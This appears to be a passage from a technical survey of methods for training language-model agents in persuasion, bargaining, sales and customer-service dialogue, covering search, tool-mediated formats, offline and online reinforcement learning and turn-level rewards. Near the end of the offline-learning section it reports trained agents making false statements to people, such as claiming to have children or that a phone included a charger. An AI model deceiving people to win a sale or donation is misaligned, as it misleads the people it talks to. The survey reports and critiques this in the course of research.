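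The search depends on how accurately the model simulates the persuadee. If the model overestimates how well people respond to a sad story, it will repeat that mistake in most rounds, and more rounds will make the wrong move look more reliable. Keeping three versions of a reply protects against an odd one but doesn't correct a bias that all three share. Only the real person's reply can correct the search, which then starts again from that reply.

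Both systems now serve mainly as baselines, as in *METRO*. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method* (2025) describes several successors, including DPDP and TRIP. DPDP uses a fast trained planner in familiar situations and starts a tree search only in complex or unfamiliar ones. TRIP takes the user's traits into account. *UP-NRPA* (2026) also builds a profile of the user to guide its search, and reports better results than these systems on donation and other tasks. It succeeded in every conversation in one emotional-support set, but the person seeking support was simulated, which suggests that the test has become too easy.

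Other researchers have made planning faster. In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026), the search gets an imagined user's answers by looking up the attributes of candidate items instead of calling a language model. Planning takes about 4 to 10 seconds per turn, and running ten times as many rounds adds only about 15 percent to that time. This works when the user wants something from a catalogue, but no catalogue lists a person's reasons for refusing to donate. *Towards Effective Structured Context Modeling for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) stores lessons from earlier searches with 50 simulated users and uses them instead of a live search, which brings the average time down to 9 seconds.

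### Turning replies into tool results

A newer method uses no planner or search and changes only the format in which the model receives the conversation. When a model uses tools, it reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues with its earlier reasoning still in its context. In an ordinary chat, the software often discards the reasoning after each reply, so at the next turn the model has its earlier replies but not the reasoning behind them.

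Tool-mediated interaction, a method that Chen and colleagues propose, makes talking to the counterpart a form of tool use. The model speaks by calling a tool named "interact", and the counterpart's reply comes back as the tool's result. If C_t is what the model can see at turn t, r_t its reasoning, a_t its action and o_{t+1} the counterpart's response, the two formats differ as follows:

Ordinary chat: C_{t+1} = C_t + a_t + o_{t+1}

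Tool-mediated: C_{t+1} = C_t + r_t + call(a_t) + result(o_{t+1})

Suppose a buyer decides to open at $180 and go no higher than $200. In the ordinary chat, the model's input at the next turn includes only the $180 offer and the seller's answer. In the tool-mediated version, the input also includes the plan to stop at $200, and it presents the whole negotiation as one unfinished task.

The researchers tested Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash in four environments: difficult social scenes from Sotopia, emotional support, the donation task and Craigslist bargaining. They ran each model without reasoning, with reasoning in an ordinary chat, and with tool-mediated interaction, for a total of 15,678 episodes. For Qwen, they ran another 2,613 episodes in which an ordinary chat retained the earlier reasoning. They couldn't do this for DeepSeek, which retains reasoning only when it uses tools.

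| Model and set-up | Social goal (0–10) | Emotional support (0–4) | Donation (out of $2) | Buyer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no reasoning | 7.92 | 1.47 | $0.63 | 0.40 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 8.19 | 1.69 | $0.68 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, reasoning retained in chat | 8.01 | 1.61 | $0.67 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, tool-mediated | 8.66 | 1.90 | $0.76 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 8.02 | 1.50 | $0.66 | 0.16 |
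| DeepSeek, reasoning | 8.09 | 1.72 | $0.67 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek, tool-mediated | 8.41 | 1.92 | $0.69 | 0.51 |

The gains are clearest in bargaining. On a television listed at $275 with a buyer's target of $192, an improvement from 0.51 to 0.73 would lower the price from about $212 to $203. The share of negotiations in which the buyer paid no more than the target price rose from 13 to 29 percent for Qwen and from 7 to 16 percent for DeepSeek. Compared with ordinary reasoning, donations rose by 12.3 percent for Qwen and 3.7 percent for DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's gain is about two cents, no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

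The transcripts suggest how the tool-mediated agents got better results. In bargaining, where both set-ups reliably reached a deal, tool-mediated buyers made opening offers that were lower by 3.7 percent of the listing price. They then raised their offers more, but their final price was still lower by 2 percent of the listing price. In the donation task, the gain came almost entirely from people to whom the ordinary agent had mentioned a sum below $1 in its first message and the tool-mediated agent had not. Tool-mediated interaction raised their donations by 21 cents for Qwen and 16 cents for DeepSeek. It made almost no difference when neither agent opened with a small sum. Each episode ended when the person first decided to donate, so a small sum suggested as a starting point could become the final amount.

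Tool-mediated agents also asked more useful questions in three emotional-support scenarios, obtaining new information in 13 of 18 conversations, compared with 2 of 18 for agents using ordinary reasoning. But the researchers chose these scenarios because tool-mediated agents had done especially well in them, so the results illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common it is.

Unlike tree search, this method reduces the computation spent on reasoning. The models used 42 to 82 percent fewer reasoning tokens per decision than in an ordinary chat with reasoning, and repeated fewer phrases from their earlier reasoning.

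The Qwen control shows that being able to see their earlier plans explains at most a small part of the agents' improvement. Retaining the reasoning in an ordinary chat raised the bargaining margin by 0.06, compared with 0.22 for the tool-mediated version, and slightly lowered the other three scores. The weights, goals and permitted actions were the same, so some of the model's weakness in pursuing a goal must come from how the conversation is presented to it. The mediator that rewrites a scattered conversation as one request is further evidence of this, since it also improves results by changing only what the model reads.

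It is less clear why the format matters. The tool format may bring out habits that the models learned from training on long tasks with tools and that an ordinary chat doesn't bring out. The labels may also matter, because a chat presents the seller's messages as coming from the user, whom the model has learned to please, while the tool format presents them as results to work with. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it also slightly changed the wording of the output instructions. Testing a model that wasn't trained to use tools would help, because such a model should gain little from the tool format if the first explanation is right.

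Language models played every counterpart in these experiments. GPT-6 Luna played the seller and the potential donor, GPT-4o played the other character in the social scenes and also scored them, and a model built for the purpose played the people seeking support. The low opening offers reduced agreement rates with GPT-6 Luna by only one to two points. A human seller might take offence at such an offer and stop replying.

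## Learning from recorded and imagined conversations

An operator that can retrain its model often has an archive of past conversations and knows which ones led to a sale or a solved problem. The simplest way to use the archive is to fine-tune the model to imitate only the successful conversations. Unlike ordinary imitation, this takes the outcome into account, but it still does not reliably identify which moves work.

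### Why copying successful conversations is not enough

A conversation may succeed because the other person was easy to persuade. In an invented example, half of all potential donors give no matter what the persuader says. A plain request persuades 10 percent of the others, while asking why they hesitate persuades 50 percent. Overall, the plain request succeeds in 55 percent of conversations and asking about the hesitation succeeds in 75 percent. But persuaders in the archive make the plain request 90 percent of the time and ask only 10 percent of the time, so asking appears in just 13 percent of the successful conversations. A model that imitates the successes will therefore mostly make the plain request.

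Failed conversations also contain good moves. Suppose a travel agent asks a customer what kind of holiday she wants, learns that she likes beaches, and then loses the sale by proposing a resort at twice her budget. In another conversation, a customer mentions beaches unprompted and the agent books her an affordable hotel. Filtering for success discards the first conversation, the only one in which the agent asks what the customer wants. The best strategy is to ask and then book the affordable hotel, but neither conversation shows both steps.

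Offline reinforcement learning can combine the two halves. It learns a policy from a fixed set of conversations, including the failures, without talking to anyone during training. The methods in this section mostly do this by estimating Q, the expected return of each move, from the relation

Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[max_{a'} Q(s', a')]

where s' is the conversation at the agent's next turn. A move is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move that could follow it. In the example, the agent is in nearly the same position in both conversations once it knows about the beach. The second conversation shows that booking an affordable hotel from there succeeds, which is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the question is therefore worth 0.95, even though the conversation that contained it failed. Researchers call this stitching. It works only if the model recognises that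 two differently worded conversations have reached a similar point.

### Estimating the value of untried replies

The maximum in this formula causes the main technical problem. An archive contains a tiny fraction of the replies an agent could give, and the estimates for all the others are guesses. Suppose ten untried replies would each succeed 30 percent of the time, but their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.8. The formula picks 0.8 and passes the error back to every earlier turn. An agent that talked to real people would try this reply and find that it works no better than the others, but an agent that learns offline can't. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, which describes training chat models on human feedback, lists over-optimistic estimates and the inability to explore as the usual reasons offline learning fails.

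One remedy is to consider only plausible replies. In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a seller on the recorded Craigslist negotiations. A fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, suggests five replies, and a program pairs each with five possible prices. The Q-function scores all 25 combinations, and the program picks one at random, favouring high scores. During training, the maximum also covers only replies the language model suggested, so the Q-function seldom has to score strange text.

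Against five simulated buyers, the best version of CHAI closed 88.7 percent of its deals, compared with 32.9 percent for the same language model without the Q-function. It earned an average of 67 percent of the listing price, counting failed deals as zero, compared with 21 percent for the plain language model. That works out to about 76 percent of the listing price on completed sales, compared with 64 percent. In one negotiation over a flat listed at $3,395 a month, a buyer asked for $3,000 and the plain language model offered it for $2,200. CHAI turned down the same request and settled on $3,300. The best of He and colleagues' older agents earned almost as much as CHAI, but it relied on moves and parsing rules that people had designed for this task.

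Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, found a way to train without generating candidate replies. Their method, ILQL, learns V, the value of a state, only from moves that occur in the data, but leans toward the better ones. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), it minimises

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. If τ is 0.8, setting V too low for a good move costs four times as much as setting it equally far too high for a bad one. Suppose agents in the data guess 80 percent of the time, which is worth 0.33, and ask 20 percent of the time, which is worth 0.86. The ordinary average is 0.44. With τ at 0.8, V rises to 0.60, and with τ at 0.99 it reaches 0.84, close to the value of always making the better move. V can't exceed the highest estimate for a move that someone actually made.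 An optional penalty also lowers the Q-values of tokens that the data don't contain.

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which the agent asks questions about a picture it can't see. The agent loses one point each turn until the conversation identifies the picture. In two harder versions, it also loses two points whenever the answer is "yes" or "no". The stricter of these applies the same penalty to other uninformative replies, such as "I can't tell". The people in the data asked many yes-or-no questions, so imitating them is a poor strategy in the harder versions.

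| Training method | Standard game | Yes/no penalty | Strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all conversations | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Copy the best conversations | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Learn values without stitching | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

In the standard game, where the data were already close to optimal, ILQL did no better than copying. In the other two games, it did better than copying the best conversations, and most of that advantage came from learning values. The method in the third row learns values by estimating how well each move turned out in the data, without assuming that the best available move follows it. Stitching improved on this method by a smaller amount.

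### Conversations that never took place

A company with a new product may have no archive. In 2023, Hong and colleagues replaced it with conversations that a language model made up. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 reads a description of the task and lists the kinds of people the agent might meet. For a travel agent, it suggested adventurers, indecisive travellers, people on a budget, luxury seekers and family planners.
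2. For each kind of person, the model writes whole conversations. The prompt specifies the person's traits and whether the agent succeeds or fails.
3. The model revises the conversations. Imagined customers tend to announce their traits without being asked, so it rewrites these passages to make the agent find out gradually. It also makes the customer's mood at the end fit the outcome.
4. ILQL fits Q and V to the results, about 50,000 conversations for each task.
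5. At run time, these values change the probabilities of a language model's replies:

π(a | s) ∝ π_LM(a | s) · exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Here π_LM is a language model fine-tuned on the data, and β sets how strongly the values influence it. In practice the formula applies to one token at a time, but it is easier to follow with whole replies. Take the customer who wants a week away in June, for whom guessing is worth 0.33 and asking 0.86. Suppose the language model guesses 80 percent of the time and asks 20 percent of the time, and β is 4. V is the same for both replies, so it cancels out. The weights are then

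Guess: 0.8 × e^(4 × 0.33) = 3.00

Ask: 0.2 × e^(4 × 0.86) = 6.24

The probability of asking rises from 20 percent to 6.24 / 9.24, or about 68 percent. With β at 8, it would be about 95 percent. A higher β also amplifies errors in the estimates. Because the formula multiplies existing probabilities, a reply that the language model would almost never give remains unlikely unless its value is far higher than those of the other replies.

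Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2 in this way for two tasks, teaching someone a concept from reinforcement learning at the right level and recommending one of 18 holiday activities. They compared it with the much larger GPT-3.5, which they had told to gather information about the user. Twelve people talked to each agent three times per task and rated it from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Teaching: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: trained GPT-2 | Travel: GPT-3.5 | Travel: trained GPT-2 |
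|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Natural conversation | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Useful questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

GPT-3.5 asked questions, but often put them all into one long questionnaire. The trained agent asked a beginner whether she had heard of machine learning and then, when she was unsure, whether she used a computer or a smartphone.

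With 50 simulated travellers, the trained agent eventually recommended the right activity 86 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-3.5 at 82 percent. But its first recommendation was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5. Its replies were also shorter, averaging 43 tokens compared with 118. The discount factor of 0.99 may have encouraged shorter replies, since training counted each token as a step.

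The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with copying the same imagined conversations. They played difficult customers themselves and had the 12 participants rate the results. The travel agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 3.4 for satisfaction, compared with 1.9 for the agent that copied every conversation and 1.5 for the one that copied only the successes. When a customer worried about the price of a luxury shopping tour, the agent that copied successes assured her that her satisfaction was its priority but suggested nothing, while the reinforcement learning agent suggested local markets. The differences are large, but the researchers had chosen situations that no single conversation in the data covered, and they expected the methods to perform similarly in ordinary ones.

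The prompt sets the outcome before GPT-3.5 writes the conversation, so the imagined customer's replies don't affect how it ends. GPT-3.5 writes the kind of conversation it associates with success or failure, and the Q-function learns these associations. They are probably sound for lessons like asking about someone's budget before recommending a hotel, but they are less reliable for persuasion, where even experienced people disagree about what works.

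### Rewriting weak moves in hindsight

Conversations written from scratch can also lack good strategies, such as ways to recover after a refusal. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts from real conversations, including those from the Save the Children task. Its premise is that a model can spot a mistake more easily once it knows how the other person reacted.

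GPT-3.5 identifies three places in a finished conversation where the persuader could have said something better. The program picks one, inserts the new line there and discards the rest of the conversation. A second model then writes a new ending, and a language model estimates the donation by comparing the new conversation with scored examples. ILQL trains a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on the resulting collection, which is five times the size of the original.

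The researchers fine-tuned the model that writes the endings on the human conversations. Without this training, many language models produced imagined people who were too agreeable and spoke too formally, which made almost any persuasive move look effective. The researchers also trained another version on only the 25 percent of conversations with the worst outcomes, so that some imagined donors would be hard to persuade.

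They tested the agents with 15 people and in 400 simulated conversations per agent. The table shows average donations out of $2.

| Agent | Real people | Simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, choosing from a list of strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| Copies the best human conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Copies the best conversations, including rewritten ones | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, imagined from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
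| Reinforcement learning, with rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

Reinforcement learning did better than imitating the best conversations in the same data in both tests, which fits the argument against only imitating successes. The benefit of rewriting is less certain. It raised donations by 21 cents with simulated donors but by only 5 cents with real people, whose donations varied too much for such a small difference to be meaningful. The researchers point out that half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, a larger share than among the real ones. Another possible reason for the gap is that GPT-3.5 both suggested the improved lines and played the simulated donors, so the lines may have worked better on them than on real people.

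In a second study, 15 people discussed a personal problem with each agent and rated the strength of their negative emotion before and after. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.7 points with the agent trained on rewritten conversations and 1.1 points with the agent trained on conversations imagined from scratch. The first agent also scored 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.7 for the second, apparently because it suggested things to do as well as sympathising.

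### A small network that advises a large model

Operators without access to a model's weights or token probabilities can't use these methods. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) used offline reinforcement learning to train a small, separate network that guides GPT-4 as it plans its replies.

The network learned from 2,500 conversations in which GPT-3.5 had asked simulated donors for money and received an average of $0.21. A language model summarised each conversation and turned the summary into a list of numbers. From these, the network learned Q(s, a, g), the probability of reaching a future situation g if the agent follows plan a in state s. For example, g might be that the donor wants to learn more or that she remains unconvinced.

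Before each reply, GPT-4 proposes a plan, and a language model describes two good and two bad ways the conversation could develop. The network estimates the probability of each, and GPT-4 can then revise its plan. In one conversation with a sceptical donor, GPT-4's first plan was to talk about the charity's achievements. The network estimated a probability of 0.11 that this would interest the donor and 0.58 that it would leave him unconvinced. GPT-4 then offered financial reports and third-party endorsements instead.

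Across 100 conversations with simulated donors told to be sceptical, GPT-4 raised $0.87 on average with this advice and $0.54 without it. GDP-Zero, the tree search described earlier, raised $0.74 with 30 simulations per decision and $0.47 with five. The new method does not use such searches, and in two other tasks it made decisions in 5 or 6 seconds, compared with 46 and 62 seconds for methods that do.

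Replacing the four possible futures with a single estimate of success reduced donations to $0.53, no better than GPT-4 without advice. A number alone apparently doesn't help a model identify what is wrong with its plan. But the researchers didn't test GPT-4 with the imagined futures but without the probabilities, so some or all of the gain could come from prompting the model to consider what might go wrong, which wouldn't require reinforcement learning.

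### Training on sales calls

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Salesman*, used more than 8,000 real telephone sales conversations, which they haven't released. Their public dataset, TeleSalesCorpus, contains 2,000 conversations that GPT-4 generated. One copy of the model played a business owner, another tried to sell the owner a promotion such as advertising credit, and a third kept track of the stage of the call and found a matching exchange from a real call for the seller to imitate.

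In training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reasons and writes several replies at the same point in a conversation. Reinforcement learning then favours those that score above the group's average. The score depends on whether the reply has the right format and resembles the expert's reply in length and meaning. It also includes a reward for the reasoning:

R = log π(reasoning | context) + log π(expert's reply | context, reasoning)

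The first term favours reasoning to which the model assigns a high probability, and the second favours reasoning that makes the expert's reply more probable. Without this reward, the final system's average score fell from 6.49 to 6.15 out of 10.

AI-Salesman uses reinforcement learning to optimize single turns, with a reward that doesn't depend on whether the customer bought anything or how she replied. Its training therefore remains close to imitation. Sales results influence the system only through a library of scripts, which the researchers extracted from past conversations with high conversion rates. During a call, a classifier predicts what the seller should do next, and a program adds a suitable script and the customer's details to the prompt. Some of these scripts may appear effective because the customers were easy to persuade.

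GPT-4 judged each system on six sales skills. The untrained model averaged 5.46, the model fine-tuned on expert replies 5.69, and the complete system 6.49. Of these three, only the complete system had scripts, so its score reflects both the scripts and its training. A version with scripts that was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning scored 5.77. The researchers conclude that imitating noisy calls first made it harder for the model to find better replies later. The scripts helped most with handling objections and explaining how to sign up, but made the agent slightly worse at keeping to its role and declining small talk. Factual accuracy when handling objections was still poor, at 4.65 out of 10, almost the same as after fine-tuning alone.

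Thirty sales professionals then played customers and compared the systems' replies. They preferred the complete system to the untrained model in 88.5 percent of comparisons and to the fine-tuned one in 75.1 percent. They know what makes a good sales pitch, but they weren't deciding whether to spend their own money.

### Limits of a fixed set of conversations

Recorded conversations have real outcomes, but they include only the moves people tried. If no seller ever offered a free trial, offline learning has no evidence of how customers would respond to one. Snell and colleagues warn that ILQL may not work when the data are highly suboptimal. An imagined or rewritten conversation can include the free trial, but a language model also makes up the customer's response, and only new conversations with customers can show whether that response is realistic.

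Call transcripts also leave out how the customer sounded. An experienced seller may mention the price early only to customers who sound interested. In the transcripts, mentioning the price early will then seem to cause sales, and a model may learn to do it with everyone. This is less of a problem with text chats, because the transcript contains nearly everything the seller knew about the customer.

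The agents can also learn to make false statements. The donation agent trained on rewritten conversations told one person that it had children. CHAI told a buyer that a phone came with a charger, though the advertisement didn't mention one. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that CHAI's reward includes no incentive for truthfulness.

All these results predate current models. CHAI, ILQL and the 2023 agents used GPT-2, the 2024 agent used an early Llama model, and the 2025 systems used GPT-4 and Qwen2.5. The comparisons with prompted models are the most outdated, because the GPT-3.5 that sent travellers a questionnaire is a weak baseline by the standards of late 2026. The comparisons between copying and reinforcement learning are more likely to remain valid, since both methods started from the same model and often used the same data. But a stronger model may already make many of the good moves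 that these small models had to learn, in which case offline training would add less.

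## Learning from live conversations and assigning credit to turns

In online reinforcement learning, the model holds new conversations during training, so it can try replies that don't appear in any recorded conversation and learn from the responses. Few companies would let a partly trained agent practise on thousands of real customers, so a user simulator normally takes the other side of the conversation.

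### The training loop

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, built a typical loop for customer service, using tasks from τ-bench. One round works as follows:

1. The program draws 32 tasks, and the current model attempts each of them eight times.
2. In each attempt, the model talks to GPT-4o, which plays the customer, and uses tools to read and change a working database. An attempt may last up to 30 turns.
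3. A program gives the attempt an outcome reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't.
4. Training makes the model's words and tool calls more probable if the attempt did better than the average of its eight, and less probable if it did worse. It skips the customer's messages and the tool results, because the model didn't write them.
5. The updated model starts on the next tasks.

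Each model first learned the basics by imitating about 2,000 generated examples. It then held roughly 33,000 conversations over 25 passes through 165 tasks.

Zhao and colleagues kept the reward this simple because they feared that giving points for well-formed tool calls would discourage the model from experimenting and encourage it to exploit those points. They also dropped τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items are in stock, because it interfered with learning to use the tools. The agent therefore had no direct incentive to pass on such facts.

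### One reward for 600 actions

Suppose an agent takes ten turns of 60 tokens each and the customer gets her refund. If each token counts as an action, the agent has taken 600 actions and received one reward. Credit assignment means working out which of those actions helped.

The method that Zhao and colleagues used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes no attempt to separate them. It compares each conversation's reward R_i with the others in its group:

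A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

A_i is the advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each token. If two of eight conversations succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token in a successful conversation gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and every token in a failed one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

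If the agent asked for the booking number twice before it succeeded, training reinforces the repeated question as strongly as the refund. Training also makes a good question less likely if the agent went on to choose the wrong flight.

Over many conversations, these errors tend to cancel. A pointless apology that appears in one of the two successes and three of the six failures gets 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero. But if by chance it appears in both successes and only two failures, it gets about +2.31, and the agent learns to apologise more. The longer the conversation, the more of these chance associations come with each reward.

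A group also provides no training signal if all its conversations succeed or all fail, because every advantage is then zero. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens early in training with groups of five. On τ²-bench, the rewards were identical in 76 percent of groups for Qwen2.5-7B and 81 percent for Qwen3-4B.

### Values for whole utterances

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) treats a whole utterance as one action, which leaves ten decisions instead of 600. A separate network, the critic, estimates the values Q(s, a) and V(s). The critic learns from stored conversations by making each estimate agree with the next one:

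Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ·V(s')

The language model still writes token by token, but every token in an utterance now shares that utterance's own advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the agent guesses a holiday 80 percent of the time and asks a question 20 percent of the time. A guess is worth 0.33 and a question 0.86, so V is about 0.44. The question's advantage is then +0.42 and the guess's is −0.11. The question's advantage stays the same even if the agent later ruins the conversation, because it reflects what usually follows a question.

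In the original experiments, ArCHer needed about a hundredth as many samples as earlier methods, but it did not improve the model in a later comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, rebuilt it on Qwen2.5-7B for the Sotopia-π social scenes. The model achieved its goal in 42.3 percent of conversations before training and 41.6 percent after. Weak tuning may partly explain this, since researchers seldom tune a competing method as carefully as their own, but a critic trained only on final outcomes also has little to learn from when conversations are long.

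Bao and colleagues found a way to compare similar turns without a critic. Before each action, their agent writes a hidden note listing what the task needs, what is still missing and how its recent tool calls went. A program then matches turns from different attempts at the same task if the pending action, the known details and the last tool result are the same. For example, several attempts may have established the restaurant's area but not the size of the party, and the agent asks for the party size in one and searches again in another. Each turn gets extra credit or blame based on how its discounted return compares with the average for that situation.

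They tested this on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, with parts of the customer's replies missing. With this method, Qwen3.5-4B completed 81.5 percent of tasks, compared with 74.8 percent after GRPO, and the 2-billion-parameter version completed 76.8 percent, compared with 72.0. Three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, so any one of these gains could be due to chance. But the method beat GRPO in all twelve comparisons across two benchmarks, two model sizes and three levels of missing information. The program could match only 30 percent of turns early in training and 48 percent at the end, and the remaining turns in each conversation still shared a single advantage.

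### Comparing two possible futures

*REFUEL* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) also does without a critic. From the same point s, the model writes two replies, a and a', and then finishes both conversations with the simulated user. If these earn R and R', training adjusts the new policy π so that

(1/η)·[log(π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) − log(π(a'|s) / π_old(a'|s))] ≈ R − R'

by minimising the squared difference between the two sides. Here π_old is the policy before the update and η sets the size of the step. Each conversation's reward is a noisy sample of its reply's Q-value, so the regression learns the difference between two Q-values. It never needs V(s), because V(s) is the same for both replies and cancels out.

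Suppose the conversation that began with a question earns 0.9, the one that began with a guess earns 0.3, and η is 1. The difference of 0.6 means training should multiply the odds of asking rather than guessing by e^0.6, or 1.82. An agent that asked 20 percent of the time would then ask about 31 percent of the time.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with REFUEL did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in long conversations. But REFUEL is designed for preference training over several turns, so this result measures which conversations a judge prefers and doesn't test whether the model can complete a booking or sale. The method also has to finish two conversations for each comparison, which takes a lot of compute when a language model plays the user.

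### Scoring each utterance

Another approach gives the agent feedback before the conversation ends. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, split each turn into a strategy and a reply that carries it out. A judge model scores progress toward the goal from 0 to 10 before and after the reply. If the score changes from s to s + g, the reward is

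(ĝ + 1) / 2, where ĝ = g / (10 − s) for a gain and g / s for a loss

A reply that raises the score from 6 to 8 closes half the remaining distance to 10 and earns 0.75. One that raises it from 2 to 4 closes a quarter and earns 0.625. If the scores of several candidate replies hardly differ, training treats the differences as noise and rewards the replies for following the strategy instead. Repeating the agent's previous reply reduces either reward. GRPO then compares candidates for the same turn, so credit for a good reply is no longer spread across the whole conversation.

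The strategy gets its own reward, based partly on the outcome the judge predicts and partly on the progress made by a reply that follows the strategy. Rewarding only immediate progress would undervalue clarifying questions, as single-turn optimization does.

On Sotopia's social scenes, imitating expert conversations raised Qwen2.5-7B's goal score from 6.74 to 8.27 out of 10, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 8.78, compared with 8.19 for GPT-4o. Imitation accounted for three quarters of the gain. On the harder scenes, imitation raised the score from 5.91 to 7.11, and reinforcement learning raised it to 7.65. Reinforcement learning that used only the goal score for both stages reached 8.56, and 7.23 on the harder scenes, so the more elaborate rewards added 0.22 and 0.42 points.

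SocialRL combines rewards for individual turns with a critic. After each turn, a model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria for each of six qualities: advancing the goal, strategy, sensitivity to the other person, staying in character, coherence, and the quality of the turn. The score for each quality is the share of its criteria that the turn passes. The turn's reward is 0.3 times a weighted average of these scores, with more weight on sensitivity early in the conversation and more on advancing the goal in the middle. The last turn also gets the outcome reward.

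The critic then compares what happened with what it expected:

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

If a turn earns a reward of 0.18 and raises the estimated value from 0.50 to 0.62, δ is 0.18 + 0.95 × 0.62 − 0.50, or about 0.27. With γ and λ both at 0.95, each turn also gets part of the credit for later δ values. The first of ten turns gets about 40 percent of the last turn's δ. The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one step can change the model.

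Averaged over four opponents, SocialRL raised goal achievement on Sotopia-π from 42.3 to 52.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.4 to 59.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.5 reached 69.0 percent without this training. The critic made a large difference. With the same rewards and GPT-5.5 as the opponent, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 52.5 to 63.3 percent with PPO, which uses a critic, but only to 53.4 percent with GRPO, which does not.

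Wang and colleagues attribute this to the baseline. By the fifth turn, one negotiation may be close to a deal and another close to collapse, but GRPO compares both with the same group average. A critic can predict a lower reward for the second, so the agent gets credit for rescuing it. They assume the critic is reasonably accurate and acknowledge that a bad enough one would reverse the advantage.

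Some methods go further and give feedback on individual tokens. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator that produces a private thought before each message. A coach model turns the thought and the message into advice about what the agent should have noticed. A copy of the agent reads this advice and rates each token of the reply already written, and the agent learns from those ratings. As in *Found in Conversation*, where models with the complete problem taught themselves to handle piecemeal ones, the teacher has information during training that the agent won't have in use.

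### Training models to ask useful questions

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) reward a reply for the conversation it leads to. To score each candidate reply, they have the model and a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns, and they repeat this several times. The reward is the average score of these continuations, which combines success at the task, a deduction for length and a judge's rating of how well the model engages the user. They simulate more turns than Zhang, Knox and Choi, who had looked one exchange ahead for factual questions, and they cover writing, coding and mathematics.

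Task performance was 18.5 percent higher on average than with the baselines, and judge models rated interactivity 46.3 percent higher. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI model, CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 percent, even though it asked extra questions. But these people wanted help with their own documents, and someone trying to resist a sales pitch may find the same questions less welcome.

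InfoPO doesn't need simulated futures. It rewards an action if the response to it changes what the agent does next. Let h be the conversation up to and including the agent's question, o the customer's answer, and y_1 to y_L the tokens of the agent's next action. The question earns

r = (1/L) · Σ_k [log π(y_k | h, o, y_{<k}) − log π(y_k | h, ∅, y_{<k})]

where ∅ replaces the answer with the words "No information found." Suppose the customer says she likes beaches and the agent searches for beach hotels. If the search has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token with her answer and −1.5 without it, the question earns 1.2. If she had said she didn't mind, the agent's next action would have been about equally likely either way, and the question would have earned almost nothing.

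Kong and colleagues also derive how much information a successful agent needs. If M possible wishes are equally likely and the agent must identify the right one with probability 1 − δ, the total must be at least

log M − h(δ) − δ·log(M − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ·log δ − (1 − δ)·log(1 − δ). For three kinds of holiday and 90 percent success, this comes to 0.70, compared with 1.10 for complete certainty. The proof compares the agent's action with its average over all possible answers. In practice, training uses a placeholder and an average per token, so the actual rewards only approximate this quantity.

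This reward measures whether an answer influenced the agent, not whether it helped. InfoPO therefore adds it to the outcome advantage, with a weight that is highest when all attempts in a group have the same outcome and falls as their outcomes differ more. Without the outcome reward, Qwen2.5-7B's average score across the benchmarks fell from 0.455 to 0.312, close to the untrained model's 0.267. When the researchers kept the weight constant, the model asked more vague, open-ended questions and wrote longer replies.

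The full method produced agents that tend to ask questions before acting. On ColBench, where an agent works out what program a user wants, it raised the share of tasks Qwen2.5-7B solved from 14.0 to 42.6 percent. The best competing method reached 35.2 percent, and GPT-4.1 without this training reached 40.3 percent. The trained model still completed fewer than one in five τ²-bench tasks in every domain.

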